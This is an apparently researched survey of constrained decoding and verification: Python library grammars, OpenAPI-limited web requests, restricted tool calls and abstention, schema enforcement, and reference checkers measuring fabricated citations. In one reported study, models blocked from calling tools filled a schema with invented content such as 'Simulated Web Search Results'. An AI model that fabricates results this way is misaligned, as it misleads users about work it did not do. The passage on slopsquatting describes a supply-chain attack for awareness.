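The model's training data probably included many programs that were written before the change and used the old parameter. Fewer programs would use the newer `orientation`, which may be why the model didn't use it even after the grammar blocked the old parameter.

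Neither program would produce a horizontal plot in any version of Matplotlib. With an older version, both would run and draw a vertical one. With a version that lacks `use_line_collection`, the free model's program stops with an error, so the programmer at least knows something is wrong. The constrained program runs, and the programmer has to look at the plot to notice the mistake.

Several other features that Miranda-Pena and colleagues give as examples of imaginary ones are also real. `tf.Session()` was a standard part of TensorFlow 1. Older versions of scikit-learn, another machine learning library, let programs import a tool called joblib from `sklearn.externals`. `numpy_indexed` is a real package that was not installed on the test machine. A list of everything that has ever existed would have let all of these errors through, so an allowed list for code has to match the versions on the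 computer where the code will run.

### Repairing code after a check

Programmers already use type checkers, which look for mistakes in code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to repair programs that had failed, and in some tests they also gave it the report from a type checker called Pyright. The table shows the results for two of the models that wrote the original code.

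| Benchmark | Original model | Code that runs | Code that passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Claude 3 | 73.1% → 80.3% | 42.7% → 44.3% |
| DS-1000 | GPT-4 | 76.8% → 82.1% | 47.7% → 48.7% |
| Odex | Claude 3 | 66.9% → 71.3% | 42.2% → 44.0% |
| Odex | GPT-4 | 57.0% → 68.1% | 35.2% → 43.2% |

On DS-1000, repair made 5.3% more of GPT-4's programs run, but only 1.0% more pass the tests. Most of the repaired programs now gave a wrong result instead of an error that anyone would notice. Repair worked much better for GPT-4 on Odex, where nearly three quarters of the newly running programs were also correct.

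The type checker, Pyright, contributed little to this. When o3-mini repaired GPT-4's Odex programs, 43.2% passed with or without Pyright's report. On DS-1000, 49.3% passed without the report, slightly more than with it.

### Web requests limited to a specification

Constrained decoding worked much better in a study of web APIs, which let a program use an online service by sending it requests. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) tested 24 open models on writing such requests in JavaScript.

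Each request goes to an endpoint, which is a web address combined with a method such as GET (to fetch data) or POST (to send it). Many services publish a specification in a standard format called OpenAPI. The specification lists every endpoint and its parameters, including each parameter's type and whether it is required.

Maninger and colleagues wrote software that turns a specification into rules for constrained decoding. After the model writes a method, the rules allow only addresses that accept it. After the address, they allow only that endpoint's parameters, and after each parameter's name, only a value of the right type. The model can't close the parameter list until it has included all the required ones.

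The main test has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. One task is to save Asana project 778899 as a template called "New Project Template" and make it public to its team. A request counts as correct only if its address, method and arguments all match the answer key.

In the harder version of the test, the model writes the whole request. Constrained decoding raised correctness by an average of 209%, to 28%. In the easier version, the code already contains the right endpoint and the model adds only the arguments. Correctness rose by an average of 143%, to 57%. Constrained decoding eliminated invented endpoints and parameters in both versions.

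The 209% is an average of each model's relative gain, so models that started near zero strongly influence it. StarCoder 1B, for example, improved more than fivefold but reached only 19%. The average also leaves out seven models that produced no working code without the constraint. For the 16 models that ran both with and without the constraint, the share of correct requests rose from 12% to 32%, an increase of about 160%.

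### What replaced the invented endpoints and parameters

The table below shows what happened to the errors. It also covers retrieval, in which a search adds the descriptions of five endpoints to the prompt and the model then writes without a constraint. The endpoint rows are averages for the same 16 models, and the argument rows cover all the open models that could use each method. "Real but wrong" means the code runs and names only things in the specification, but doesn't match the answer key.

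| Part of the request | Method | Right | Real but wrong | Invented | Doesn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Unrestricted | 38% | 22% | 31% | 8% |
| Endpoint | Constrained | 45% | 36% | 0% | 19% |
| Endpoint | Retrieval | 72% | 8% | 6% | 15% |
| Arguments | Unrestricted | 26% | 33% | 39% | 2% |
| Arguments | Constrained | 57% | 28% | 0% | 15% |
| Arguments | Retrieval | 25% | 53% | 15% | 7% |

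When the models had to choose an endpoint, the constraint reduced invented endpoints by 31 points but increased correct ones by only 7. Real but wrong endpoints rose by 14 points, and code that doesn't run rose by 11. These are net changes, so the results for some individual requests may have changed in other ways.

The results for arguments were very different. The constraint cut the share of requests with invented parameters by 39 percentage points and raised the share of correct requests by 31. This explains why many more whole requests were correct even though the choice of endpoint improved only a little. Among requests with the right endpoint, about a third were fully correct without the constraint and about 70% with it.

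This is probably because the task description already supplies most of the arguments. In the Asana example, the description gives the project's number and the template's name, so the model mainly has to match these values to the right parameters. Once the endpoint is known, the specification allows only a limited set of parameter names, and a model that would get the exact name wrong unaided can often pick the right one from that set. Choosing an endpoint is harder because several of the permitted endpoints may seem plausible if the model hasn't learned how the service organizes its addresses.

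Retrieval showed the opposite pattern, improving the endpoints but not the arguments. It nearly doubled the share of correct endpoints, because the search put the correct description among the five for 95.2% of tasks. Invented parameters became much less common, but requests with real but wrong ones rose from 33% to 53%. Maninger and colleagues found that models tended to add optional parameters from the descriptions even when the task didn't call for them. One was Asana's `opt_pretty`, which makes responses easier for people to read and appears in the description of every Asana endpoint.

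Combining the two methods gave the best average for whole requests, 37% across 23 models, compared with 28% for the constraint alone. For arguments, the combination scored 48%, which was worse than the constraint alone at 57%.

The extra code that doesn't run is a drawback, but it is easier to handle than a wrong request. Maninger and colleagues point out that a code editor can discard a suggestion that fails a syntax check and generate another.

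Even a detailed specification leaves some rules out of its machine-readable part. For example, Google Calendar's specification gives the maximum of 250 entries per page of results only in plain text, so the constraint would allow a request for 1,000.

### Tasks from real programs

Maninger and colleagues also took 28 tasks from programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, covering 11 services. Unrestricted models did better on these tasks, perhaps because their training data contained many examples of these common requests. Among models that produced working code, an average of 47% of whole requests were correct without the constraint, so there were fewer errors to fix. Adding the constraint raised correctness by an average of 69% for whole requests and 18% for arguments.

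Under the constraint, 6 of 23 models did worse on whole requests and 3 did worse on arguments. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, the smallest model in the study, had the largest drop, from 11 correct requests to 2. The other five that did worse on whole requests lost one to three tasks each. With only 28 tasks, a loss of one or two is weak evidence about a particular model.

Maninger and colleagues attribute the losses to the rise in code that doesn't run, but still recommend constrained decoding "unconditionally" for this kind of task. The results for most of the models support using it, but "unconditionally" is too strong, because the constraint can do more harm than good when a small model handles common requests.

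### Why the two studies came out so differently

A restriction that interferes with every answer is worthwhile only if it prevents many errors, and the web API study began with more errors that a list could prevent than the tests of Python libraries did. Without the constraint, 31% of the endpoints in the web API study were invented, and 39% of the requests in the easier version contained an invented parameter. In the Python tests, nonexistent features affected between 5.4% and 22.2% of programs, and a grammar could have caught only a small part of those errors.

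The lists also differ in size and quality. The largest specification that Maninger and colleagues used, for GitHub, has 523 endpoints, and once the model chooses one, it can use only that endpoint's parameters. BigCodeBench involves 139 libraries, and a program can combine their functions in any order. Developers write OpenAPI specifications for software to read, with types and required fields marked, whereas library documentation is mostly for people and can leave out details that a grammar needs.

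Restricting the options also narrows down the answer more for some tasks than for others. A web request has a fixed structure, and its answer key specifies one correct result. A Python program needs a method for solving the problem as well as valid function names. The grammar can rule out `use_line_collection`, but any combination of the remaining `plt.stem` parameters could be valid. One of them is necessary only because the request is for a horizontal plot, and the grammar contains no information about the request.

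Both studies used fairly weak models, and all the open models in the web API study date from 2024 or earlier. A stronger model may invent fewer names without a constraint, in which case adding one would help less.

### Invented package names

Models sometimes invent the names of packages too, which have to be installed before a program can use the libraries they contain. According to Miranda-Pena and colleagues, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo did so 4% of the time and CodeLlama 7B, a smaller open model, 26% of the time. The models still invented packages when they always chose the most probable token, so randomness in generation was not the cause.

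One safeguard is to look up each package name in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. This catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it, and almost anyone can upload a package under an unused name.

An attacker can look for nonexistent packages that a model often recommends when programmers ask similar questions, then register one of those names and upload harmful code. A programmer who follows the model's advice installs that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular names.

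Once an attacker registers a package name that a model invented, a registry lookup stops flagging it, even though the model's answer is the same. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 packages and invents 40 of the names, the rate for GPT-4 Turbo. At first, the lookup flags all 40. If attackers then register 10 of them, it flags 30 and approves the 10 that could do the most damage. The measured fabrication rate falls from 4% to 3%, although the model has not improved and its advice has become more dangerous.

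Constrained decoding would have the same weakness if its allowed list were the whole registry. It could also create new mistakes, because if the model starts to write a package name that doesn't exist, the mask can steer it to a registered name with the same beginning. Some of those names may belong to malicious packages that imitate popular ones.

The underlying problem is that something can exist without being trustworthy. A name enters a public registry when someone uploads a package, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. A web service's specification is safer because an outsider can't add an endpoint to Google Calendar. Scholarly indexes are less protected, since fake papers can enter them.

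A company can instead keep its own list of packages its staff have reviewed, including which versions are safe. The grammar built by Miranda-Pena and colleagues uses a simple form of this by allowing imports only from packages already installed on the machine. It would still block an invented package name if an attacker registered it.

A shorter list also blocks useful packages that nobody has reviewed yet, such as `numpy_indexed` on a machine where it isn't installed. The programmer can ask for a review, but only if the system keeps the model's original suggestion, and a mask alone doesn't keep it.

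## Tool calls limited to a list of valid names and fields

A programmer can usually read a suggested function call before running it, but when a language model works as an agent, carrying out tasks for a user, software often runs its calls immediately. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the fields it accepts. In response to a request, the model writes a tool's name and values for its fields, and the software runs the tool and returns the result.

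Sometimes none of the tools fits, and the model should not call any. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gives the example of a router (a model that picks the tool for each request) sending a legal question to a weather service. *T-Lens* (2026) points out that an inappropriate call can also leak a user's data or trigger an unwanted action.

Models sometimes call irrelevant tools even without any restriction. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) offered models only irrelevant tools. Leading models refrained from calling any of them 80.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for openly available models.

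Constrained decoding addresses a different problem: calls that name a nonexistent tool or break the required syntax. In an early test reported in *Don't Fine-Tune, Decode* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), it eliminated all syntax errors and raised the accuracy of Mistral-Instruct, a general-purpose model, from 0% to 52%. In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), OpenAI promised developers output that exactly matches their schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type of value each one takes. A schema can also limit a field to fixed values, such as the names of the available tools, but it can't determine whether a request needs any of them.

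### A test with "None" on the list

Lee tested whether a restriction makes models worse at declining to call a tool, even when the restriction allows them to decline. The test used requests from the MetaTool benchmark, such as one for a car park with free spaces near Marina Bay Sands in Singapore. Each request appears twice, once with ten tools that include the right one and once with ten different tools, none of which fits. The prompt for the second version includes an instruction to answer "None" if no tool fits.

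Lee drew 200 of these pairs at random and gave them to three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. The Korean versions translate only the user's request. The prompt stayed the same across three conditions:

- Free: the model writes up to 256 tokens with no restriction.
- One line: the model can write anything, but generation stops at the end of the first line.
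- Restricted: the model has one line and can write only one of the ten tool names or "None".

The table gives the percentage of correct answers over five runs. An answer that names two or more tools counts as wrong when one of them is needed. When no tool fits, an answer counts as correct only if "None" comes before any tool name.

| Model and language | A tool fits: free | One line | Restricted | No tool fits: free | One line | Restricted |
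|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 26.0 | 16.5 | 43.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 18.5 | 6.0 | 38.5 | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 33.8 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 30.9 | 30.5 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| 4B, English | 12.9 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| 4B, Korean | 6.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 |

The restriction improved tool selection over free generation in all six combinations of model and language, by 10 to 63 points. But models correctly declined to call a tool less often in four of them, by 8.8 to 29.5 points, with little change in the other two. A restricted model can write only "None" or a listed name, so whenever it failed to decline, it called a real tool that didn't fit the request. The smallest model did this for 64.5% of the English requests that needed no tool.

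Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how many requests need no tool. For the 1.7B model in English, it raised accuracy by 11.2 points on requests that need a tool and lowered it by 26.5 points on the rest. If all errors count equally, the restriction lowers overall accuracy once more than about 30% of requests need no tool. For the 4B model in English, that threshold is about 87%.

### The effect of stopping after one line

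This kind of restriction also ends the answer once the name is complete. Comparing only free and restricted output would therefore not show whether a difference came from limiting the names or from ending the answer there. The one-line condition separates these two changes.

With the smallest model in Korean, stopping the output after one line lowered correct abstention by 20.0 points, and then limiting the permitted words raised it by 19.5. If Lee had not tested the one-line stop separately, Lee would have seen only the net change of −0.5 points and could have concluded that the word restriction did nothing.

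With the 4B model, the opposite risk is crediting the list for a gain that came mostly from stopping early. The model's unrestricted answers often named several tools, and stopping them after one line raised its tool selection in English from 12.9% to 66.6% without reducing abstention. Adding the list raised tool selection by another 5.9 points but lowered abstention by 8.8 points.

### Repair, not improvement

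Across all five runs, the restriction turned 698 responses that were wrong under the one-line condition into correct abstentions. In 545 of these (78%), the one-line output had contained no readable answer. In none of the 698 had the scoring rule rejected a correct decision. Lee describes the effect as repair, not improvement, because the restriction made the output readable without making the model better at judging when to act.

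The accuracy figures imply that the restriction also broke about 1,180 correct abstentions in the same comparison, well over the number it repaired.

The repaired answers still need explaining, because the model had to choose "None" over ten tool names. Lee argues that the smallest model was not simply defaulting to "None" in Korean, because its tool selection improved too. But the benchmark weakens this argument, since every prompt with no suitable tool includes two worked examples answered "None", while prompts that need a tool include no such examples. A model that copied the examples would do better on the first group without doing worse on the second.

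Accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of error. Lee's scoring counts both an unreadable answer and a valid call to the wrong tool as errors, but software can reject the first and will run the second. For the two smaller models, the share of outputs that named a tool when none fitted was 17 to 24 percentage points higher under restricted generation than under free generation. That includes the Korean test of the 0.6B model, in which abstention accuracy barely changed.

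The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, counts any answer without a readable call as a correct decision to call nothing. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a score of 100% on this test that fell to 87.5% when the software read malformed output more leniently. Restricting a model to valid names and fields could therefore lower its score just by making its bad calls readable.

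### A threshold in the masked probability

Lee also measured the share of first-token probability that the mask removed, which is one minus the feasible mass. In an analysis added after seeing the results, this share strongly predicted the harm to abstention above a threshold of about 0.48 (uncertainty interval 0.32 to 0.52), but did not predict it below that.

A threshold near one half would make sense because the models always took the most probable token, so a mask changes the first step only if that token is forbidden. If one forbidden token holds nearly all of the masked probability, it must outrank every permitted token once its share exceeds one half. Lee did not test this explanation, and the threshold may not hold for every model. In the analysis planned in advance, masked probability clearly predicted lost abstentions for the two larger models but not for the smallest.

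The amount of probability the mask removed did not explain the differences between languages either. The mask removed more in Korean for all three models. Yet among requests that a model had handled correctly in both languages, the restriction broke more abstentions in English than in Korean for the smallest and largest models. Both of Lee's predictions about language failed.

### How far the abstention result extends

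The experiment used raw text completion, but developers normally run these models in a chat format. In a side test with that format, the models produced far fewer unreadable outputs, so a mask would have had less to repair. Lee also used only one set of inference software and collected results under all three conditions for only three models.

In a wider comparison of sixteen models, the benefit of the restriction depended on how many requests a model had been getting wrong, which suggests another explanation for the gains. Lee could not show that unreadable errors mattered more than readable ones. The evidence for "repair" therefore comes from the individual answers, not from the pattern across models.

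An earlier study, *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), fits this wider pattern. It also restricted models to a list that included "None". The table shows how often each model correctly abstained when no tool fitted. The last column covers a different remedy, which renames the tools and leaves the output unrestricted.

| Model | Unrestricted | Restricted | Renamed tools |
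|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.6% | 60.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3% | 78.4% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.6% | 72.3% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 66.2% | 66.0% |

The restriction hurt the model that had abstained most reliably and helped the two that had abstained least. So even with "None" on the list, a model may choose it less often than it did without the restriction.

The renaming method addresses small models' tendency to invent a plausible tool name instead of using the unfamiliar one on the list. Each model proposes 32 names for a tool from its description, and the system adopts the name with the most close variants among the proposals. With Llama 3.1 8B, this cut errors involving invented names by 80%. Abstention improved for all four models. The method fits the list to the names the model tends to produce, without changing that tendency. Replacing each invented name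 with the nearest valid one afterwards helped much less, rarely adding more than one point on MetaTool.

### A schema that blocks every call

Lee's list always contained the right answer, but *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a configuration, found in a working business system, in which the mask removed the right answer. The system gave a model lookup tools and also required its final reply to follow a JSON schema.

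The six open models tested had 20 to 397 billion parameters, and their tasks included checking whether a company was legitimate. All six called tools in every session without the schema and in none with it. From the first token, the software blocked any token the schema did not allow. Tool calls in the Qwen models begin with an angle bracket, which JSON does not allow at that point, so these models could not start one.

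Ordering the model to use a tool changed nothing. Nor did fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples, because the mask still blocked the call.

The models filled in the schema anyway. Some returned empty lists, and some set a field called `need_search` to true without searching. One model gave a buyer's background as "Simulated Web Search Results". Here the restriction helped cause fabrication by cutting the models off from the information they needed while still requiring an answer.

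Li and colleagues fixed this by having the model first call tools with no schema, then write its reply under the schema with the tool results in its prompt. Tool use returned to 100%, and every reply still matched the schema. Each test had only five rounds per condition, but the drop in tool use from every session to none is hard to attribute to chance.

### Valid objects with wrong answers

Even when a model can write the right answer, a schema may do more to make its wrong answers well-formed than to correct them. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and other short problems with known answers. Ray compared prompting for JSON with using constrained decoding to enforce a schema with a single answer field.

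Enforcement raised the share of output that matched the schema from 61.5% to 100%. Answer accuracy, which also credits right answers in broken JSON, fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Ray's figures divide the output as follows:

| Outcome | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

The share of answers that were both valid and correct changed by one point, which is within the margin of error. Invalid outputs disappeared, but outputs that were valid but wrong rose by almost the same amount, so a check of the format alone would have passed every output.

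Enforcing the schema lowered answer accuracy on arithmetic from 32.2% to 5.3%. Without enforcement, most of the right answers came in output that broke the schema, perhaps because the models wrote out their working, which doesn't fit in a single answer field. On logic problems, enforcement raised the share of usable right answers from 27.2% to 33.3%.

One model, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), gained overall. It was poor at following a request for JSON, and enforcing the schema raised its answer accuracy from about 13% to 18.7%. Ray's "constraint tax", the measure in the paper's title, doesn't show this gain because it records any gain as a loss of zero. SmolLM2's accuracy also changed when Ray ran the enforced schema on different software.

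### The 30-minute meeting

Ray's calendar test is closer to everyday tool use. A user asks for a meeting, and Qwen2.5 1.5B has to fill in a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Ray ran 200 requests in each condition, and every output matched the schema whether or not the software enforced it.

Without enforcement, 183 of the 200 calls (91.5%) were correct, compared with 96 (48.0%) with enforcement. Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong, and two had both the duration and the topic wrong.

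In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. Under the schema, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but wrote a duration of 180 minutes. The schema accepts any whole number of at least 1, so 180 passes. A calendar program would book three hours, and the entry would show no sign of an error. To catch it, software would have to compare the duration with the user's request.

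This result is surprising because masking never lowers the probability of a permitted token. The model was already writing valid objects, most of them right. If the mask had allowed those same token sequences, the model should have kept producing them at least as often.

Something in the setup must therefore have differed. The software may have enforced a spacing or field order that the validity check ignored, in which case the mask could have forbidden the model's usual way of writing a correct object. Ray located the errors in one field but did not isolate their cause. The result is a good reason to test enforcement on the software that will run it, but weak evidence that restricting fields generally makes models misread durations.

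### Reasoning freely and constraining late

Ray recommends letting the model solve the problem first and applying the schema afterwards. In the calendar test, a version with "delayed packaging" scored 91.5%. That version only put the answers from the unenforced condition into a standard form, so it was bound to get the same score as that condition and adds no separate support for the recommendation.

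A separate test offers some real evidence. Four small models answered 20 problems of each type in several formats.

| Format | Answer accuracy | Matches schema |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 31.5% | 70.0% |
| Schema with only an answer | 26.8% | 99.0% |
| Schema with reasoning and an answer | 36.5% | 97.8% |
| Free reasoning, schema afterwards | 40.7% | 100% |

Letting the model reason within the schema helped, and letting it reason outside the schema helped more. The test was small, so Ray treats it only as a guide to design.

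Larger experiments gave similar results. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic. They had the models answer freely and reformat the answer in a second step. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worsened it in 2. Letting the models think before giving a single formatted answer raised accuracy more on average, by 9.2 points rather than 6.8, but significantly worsened it in 11 comparisons.

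A second call takes time, so *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps. The model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, which switches on the mask. The trigger has to be something the model won't write by accident, or the mask will interrupt its reasoning.

The model can also fail by leaving an empty answer. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), which uses a similar design, notes that its guarantee holds only if the model finishes reasoning before it runs out of tokens. Otherwise, the answer is empty.

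Every task in these tests had an answer, so the tests don't show whether late restriction would preserve a model's ability to abstain. It might help to ask the model whether any tool fits before asking it to choose one. A similar separate question helped models identify names in newspapers that had no entry in a knowledge base, but it made them reject too many correct entries in other texts.

### Larger and current models

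The losses Lee and Ray measured come from models with at most 4 billion parameters and should not be assumed to hold for larger ones. Results for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are mixed. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) required JSON answers to school arithmetic problems and counted an answer only if it was right and valid. Adding constrained decoding to a basic prompt, with the formatting instructions left to the decoder, lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 74.3% to 46.9%. Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 0% to 22.9%, because without the constraint it had wrapped every answer in formatting that made the JSON unreadable. A better prompt raised both scores above 85% without constrained decoding, although the researchers work for the company that developed the method used to improve the prompt.

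*The Format Tax* found that three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing JSON did little harm to any of them and slightly raised the average scores of Claude and Grok.

However, requiring GPT-5.4-nano to answer mathematics problems in XML, a less common format, lowered its accuracy by 59 points. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would solve the problem.

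These results concern how a model writes an answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick warn against applying them to function calls, where the restriction determines which answers are possible. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini kept calling tools under a schema that stopped all six open models from calling them. The largest of those six had 397 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem.

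Stronger models still misjudge when to call a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls and missed necessary ones. Among the unrestricted models that Lee, Song and colleagues tested on requests with no suitable tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly abstained 84.3% of the time, GPT-4.1-mini 76.3%, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano 99.0%. But GPT-4.1-nano chose correctly between similar tools only 56.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for Claude. A high abstention score can therefore reflect a general reluctance to call tools.

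OpenAI offers schema enforcement for function calls on its latest models, according to its current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*. None of these studies measured whether such a model calls a tool more often when a schema limits it to a list that includes "None". A developer can test this by sending the same requests with and without the schema, as long as a good share of them need no tool.

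## References in research papers checked against databases

A wrong reference in a research paper can go unnoticed for years because few readers look it up. Software can test references in two ways. An existence check searches publication databases for the cited work, and a support check compares the text of that work with the claim that cites it.

### How an existence check works

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks in four steps whether each cited work exists. They ran it on papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security.

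1. A parser splits the reference into title, authors, venue and year. If the search later finds nothing, a language model parses the reference again, in case the parser garbled it.
2. The checker searches for the title among references it has already verified, then in DBLP (an index of computer science papers), Google Scholar and the open web.
3. It measures how similar the title is to each one it found, by counting the characters it would have to change to turn one into the other.
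4. If the best match is more than 90% similar, the reference passes. Otherwise the checker flags it for a person to examine.

Xu and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing two groups of references. Only 0.4% of those in real papers scored 90% or less, compared with 50.3% of those that language models wrote on request. A higher threshold would flag more real references with typos, and a lower one would pass more invented titles.

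Even at a 90% threshold, a 100-character title can have nine wrong characters and still pass. An invented title that begins with "Unsupervised" could match a real one that begins with "Supervised", because they differ by two letters. The checker also ignores authors and years when it decides, so it would pass a real title paired with another paper's authors, which Naboulsi counts as a fabrication.

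*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. Its system compares a reference's title, authors, venue and identifier with the records it finds, and labels the reference fake if any of them is inconsistent. In one of the paper's examples, other tools accepted a reference to a real paper, but this system flagged it because an author's name was wrong. The system checks only bibliographic details, not whether the cited paper supports the claim, although the subtitle, "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", suggests otherwise.

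### False alarms and missed fabrications

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, such as an unverifiable work, a wrong title or a wrong identifier.

| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
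|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. But every tool flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr blame errors in reading PDF files, gaps in the databases and inconsistent records.

Gaps in databases cause the most false alarms when a checker treats one failed search as proof that a reference is bad. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) let GPT-5.1 look up references in three databases. The model caught 96.7% of the bad references but also flagged 47.8% of the valid ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Each database lacks many real papers, so Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several sources lack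 it or its details contradict a record.

Invented references are rare in published papers, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a batch of 10,000 references contains 39 invented ones, about the share that one study estimated for the preprint server arXiv in 2025. At the rates above, GPT-5.1 would catch 38 of them and wrongly flag about 4,760 real references, so only one flag in 127 would be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without lookups, catching 91.6% of the bad references and flagging 16.1% of the valid ones. In the same batch, only one in 46 of its flags would be right.

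Kim and colleagues got much better results by running their own rule-based checker first and passing only its uncertain cases to Claude. This combination caught 99.0% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones, so about one flag in 11 would be right. They treat the figure as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the test.

Most models missed titles that differed from a real one by one or two words and author lists swapped between papers. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of valid references to older papers and 75.9% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. The rate was higher for the newer papers most likely because the model had not seen them in training.

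A checker can use a language model more safely if the model is allowed to confirm that a reference is real but not to decide that it is fake. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes such a design. When the databases had no match, a model searched the web for the work, and if it also found nothing, a person took over.

The checker that Xu and colleagues built raised few false alarms relative to the 2.2 million references it checked. It flagged 2,530, of which 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites or other nonacademic sources, and 739 were invalid. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to sort them. The researchers also examined 400 references that had passed and found none invalid, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean some 16,000 missed references.

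### How common invented references are

Language models invent references at very different rates. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from late 2024 and 2025 for lists of papers in 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 50.9%. Across all models, 27.6% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025.

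Published papers contain far fewer fabricated references, since most references do not come straight from a model's memory. Three large studies from 2026 estimate how many there are. Xu and colleagues examined conference papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science and law) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited PubMed Central alone and published its results as a letter in *The Lancet*.

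| Study | References | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million in 56,381 papers | 2020–2025 | Invalid references in 1.07% of papers overall and 1.61% in 2025 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million in 2.5 million papers | 2020–2025 | In August 2025, 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million in about 2.5 million papers | January 2023 to February 2026 | Invented references in 1 of 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 of 458 in 2025 and 1 of 277 in early 2026 |

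The conference study gives the clearest individual cases, because people checked every flagged reference. It found 603 references that nobody could trace and 136 that gave wrong details for a real work. Some of the 603 may be internal or poorly indexed papers rather than inventions by a language model. From 2020 to 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers each year had an invalid reference, which is more than half the 2025 rate.

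Zhao and colleagues estimate the total number of invented references without classifying individual ones. They measure the share of cited titles that match nothing in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, then subtract the share from before ChatGPT, when typing errors and missing records caused most failures. From the excess, they estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued. The subtraction removes ordinary matching errors only if their rate stayed the same. The method also misses references that combine a real title with invented authors.

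The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, so it would have missed any invented reference that had neither. It counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier led to a different work and the title appeared in no major database. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the total as 4,046.

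That restriction may explain much of the gap between two studies of the same archive. In the last quarter of 2025, the *Lancet* team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, about one-twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. The two studies agree on a steep rise, but the true level is much less certain. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a twelvefold rise in two years for the biomedical audit.

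Neither study proves that a language model invented any particular reference, because paper mills and dishonest authors also invent them. But Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of invented references in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance. Most affected papers have only a few invented references among many real ones, so the problem does not come mainly from a few wholly fake manuscripts.

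Peer review removes few nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through journal publication and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained. Some editors do check for them. The co-lead editor of a political economy journal told Nature that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month because of fake references.

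### arXiv's penalty

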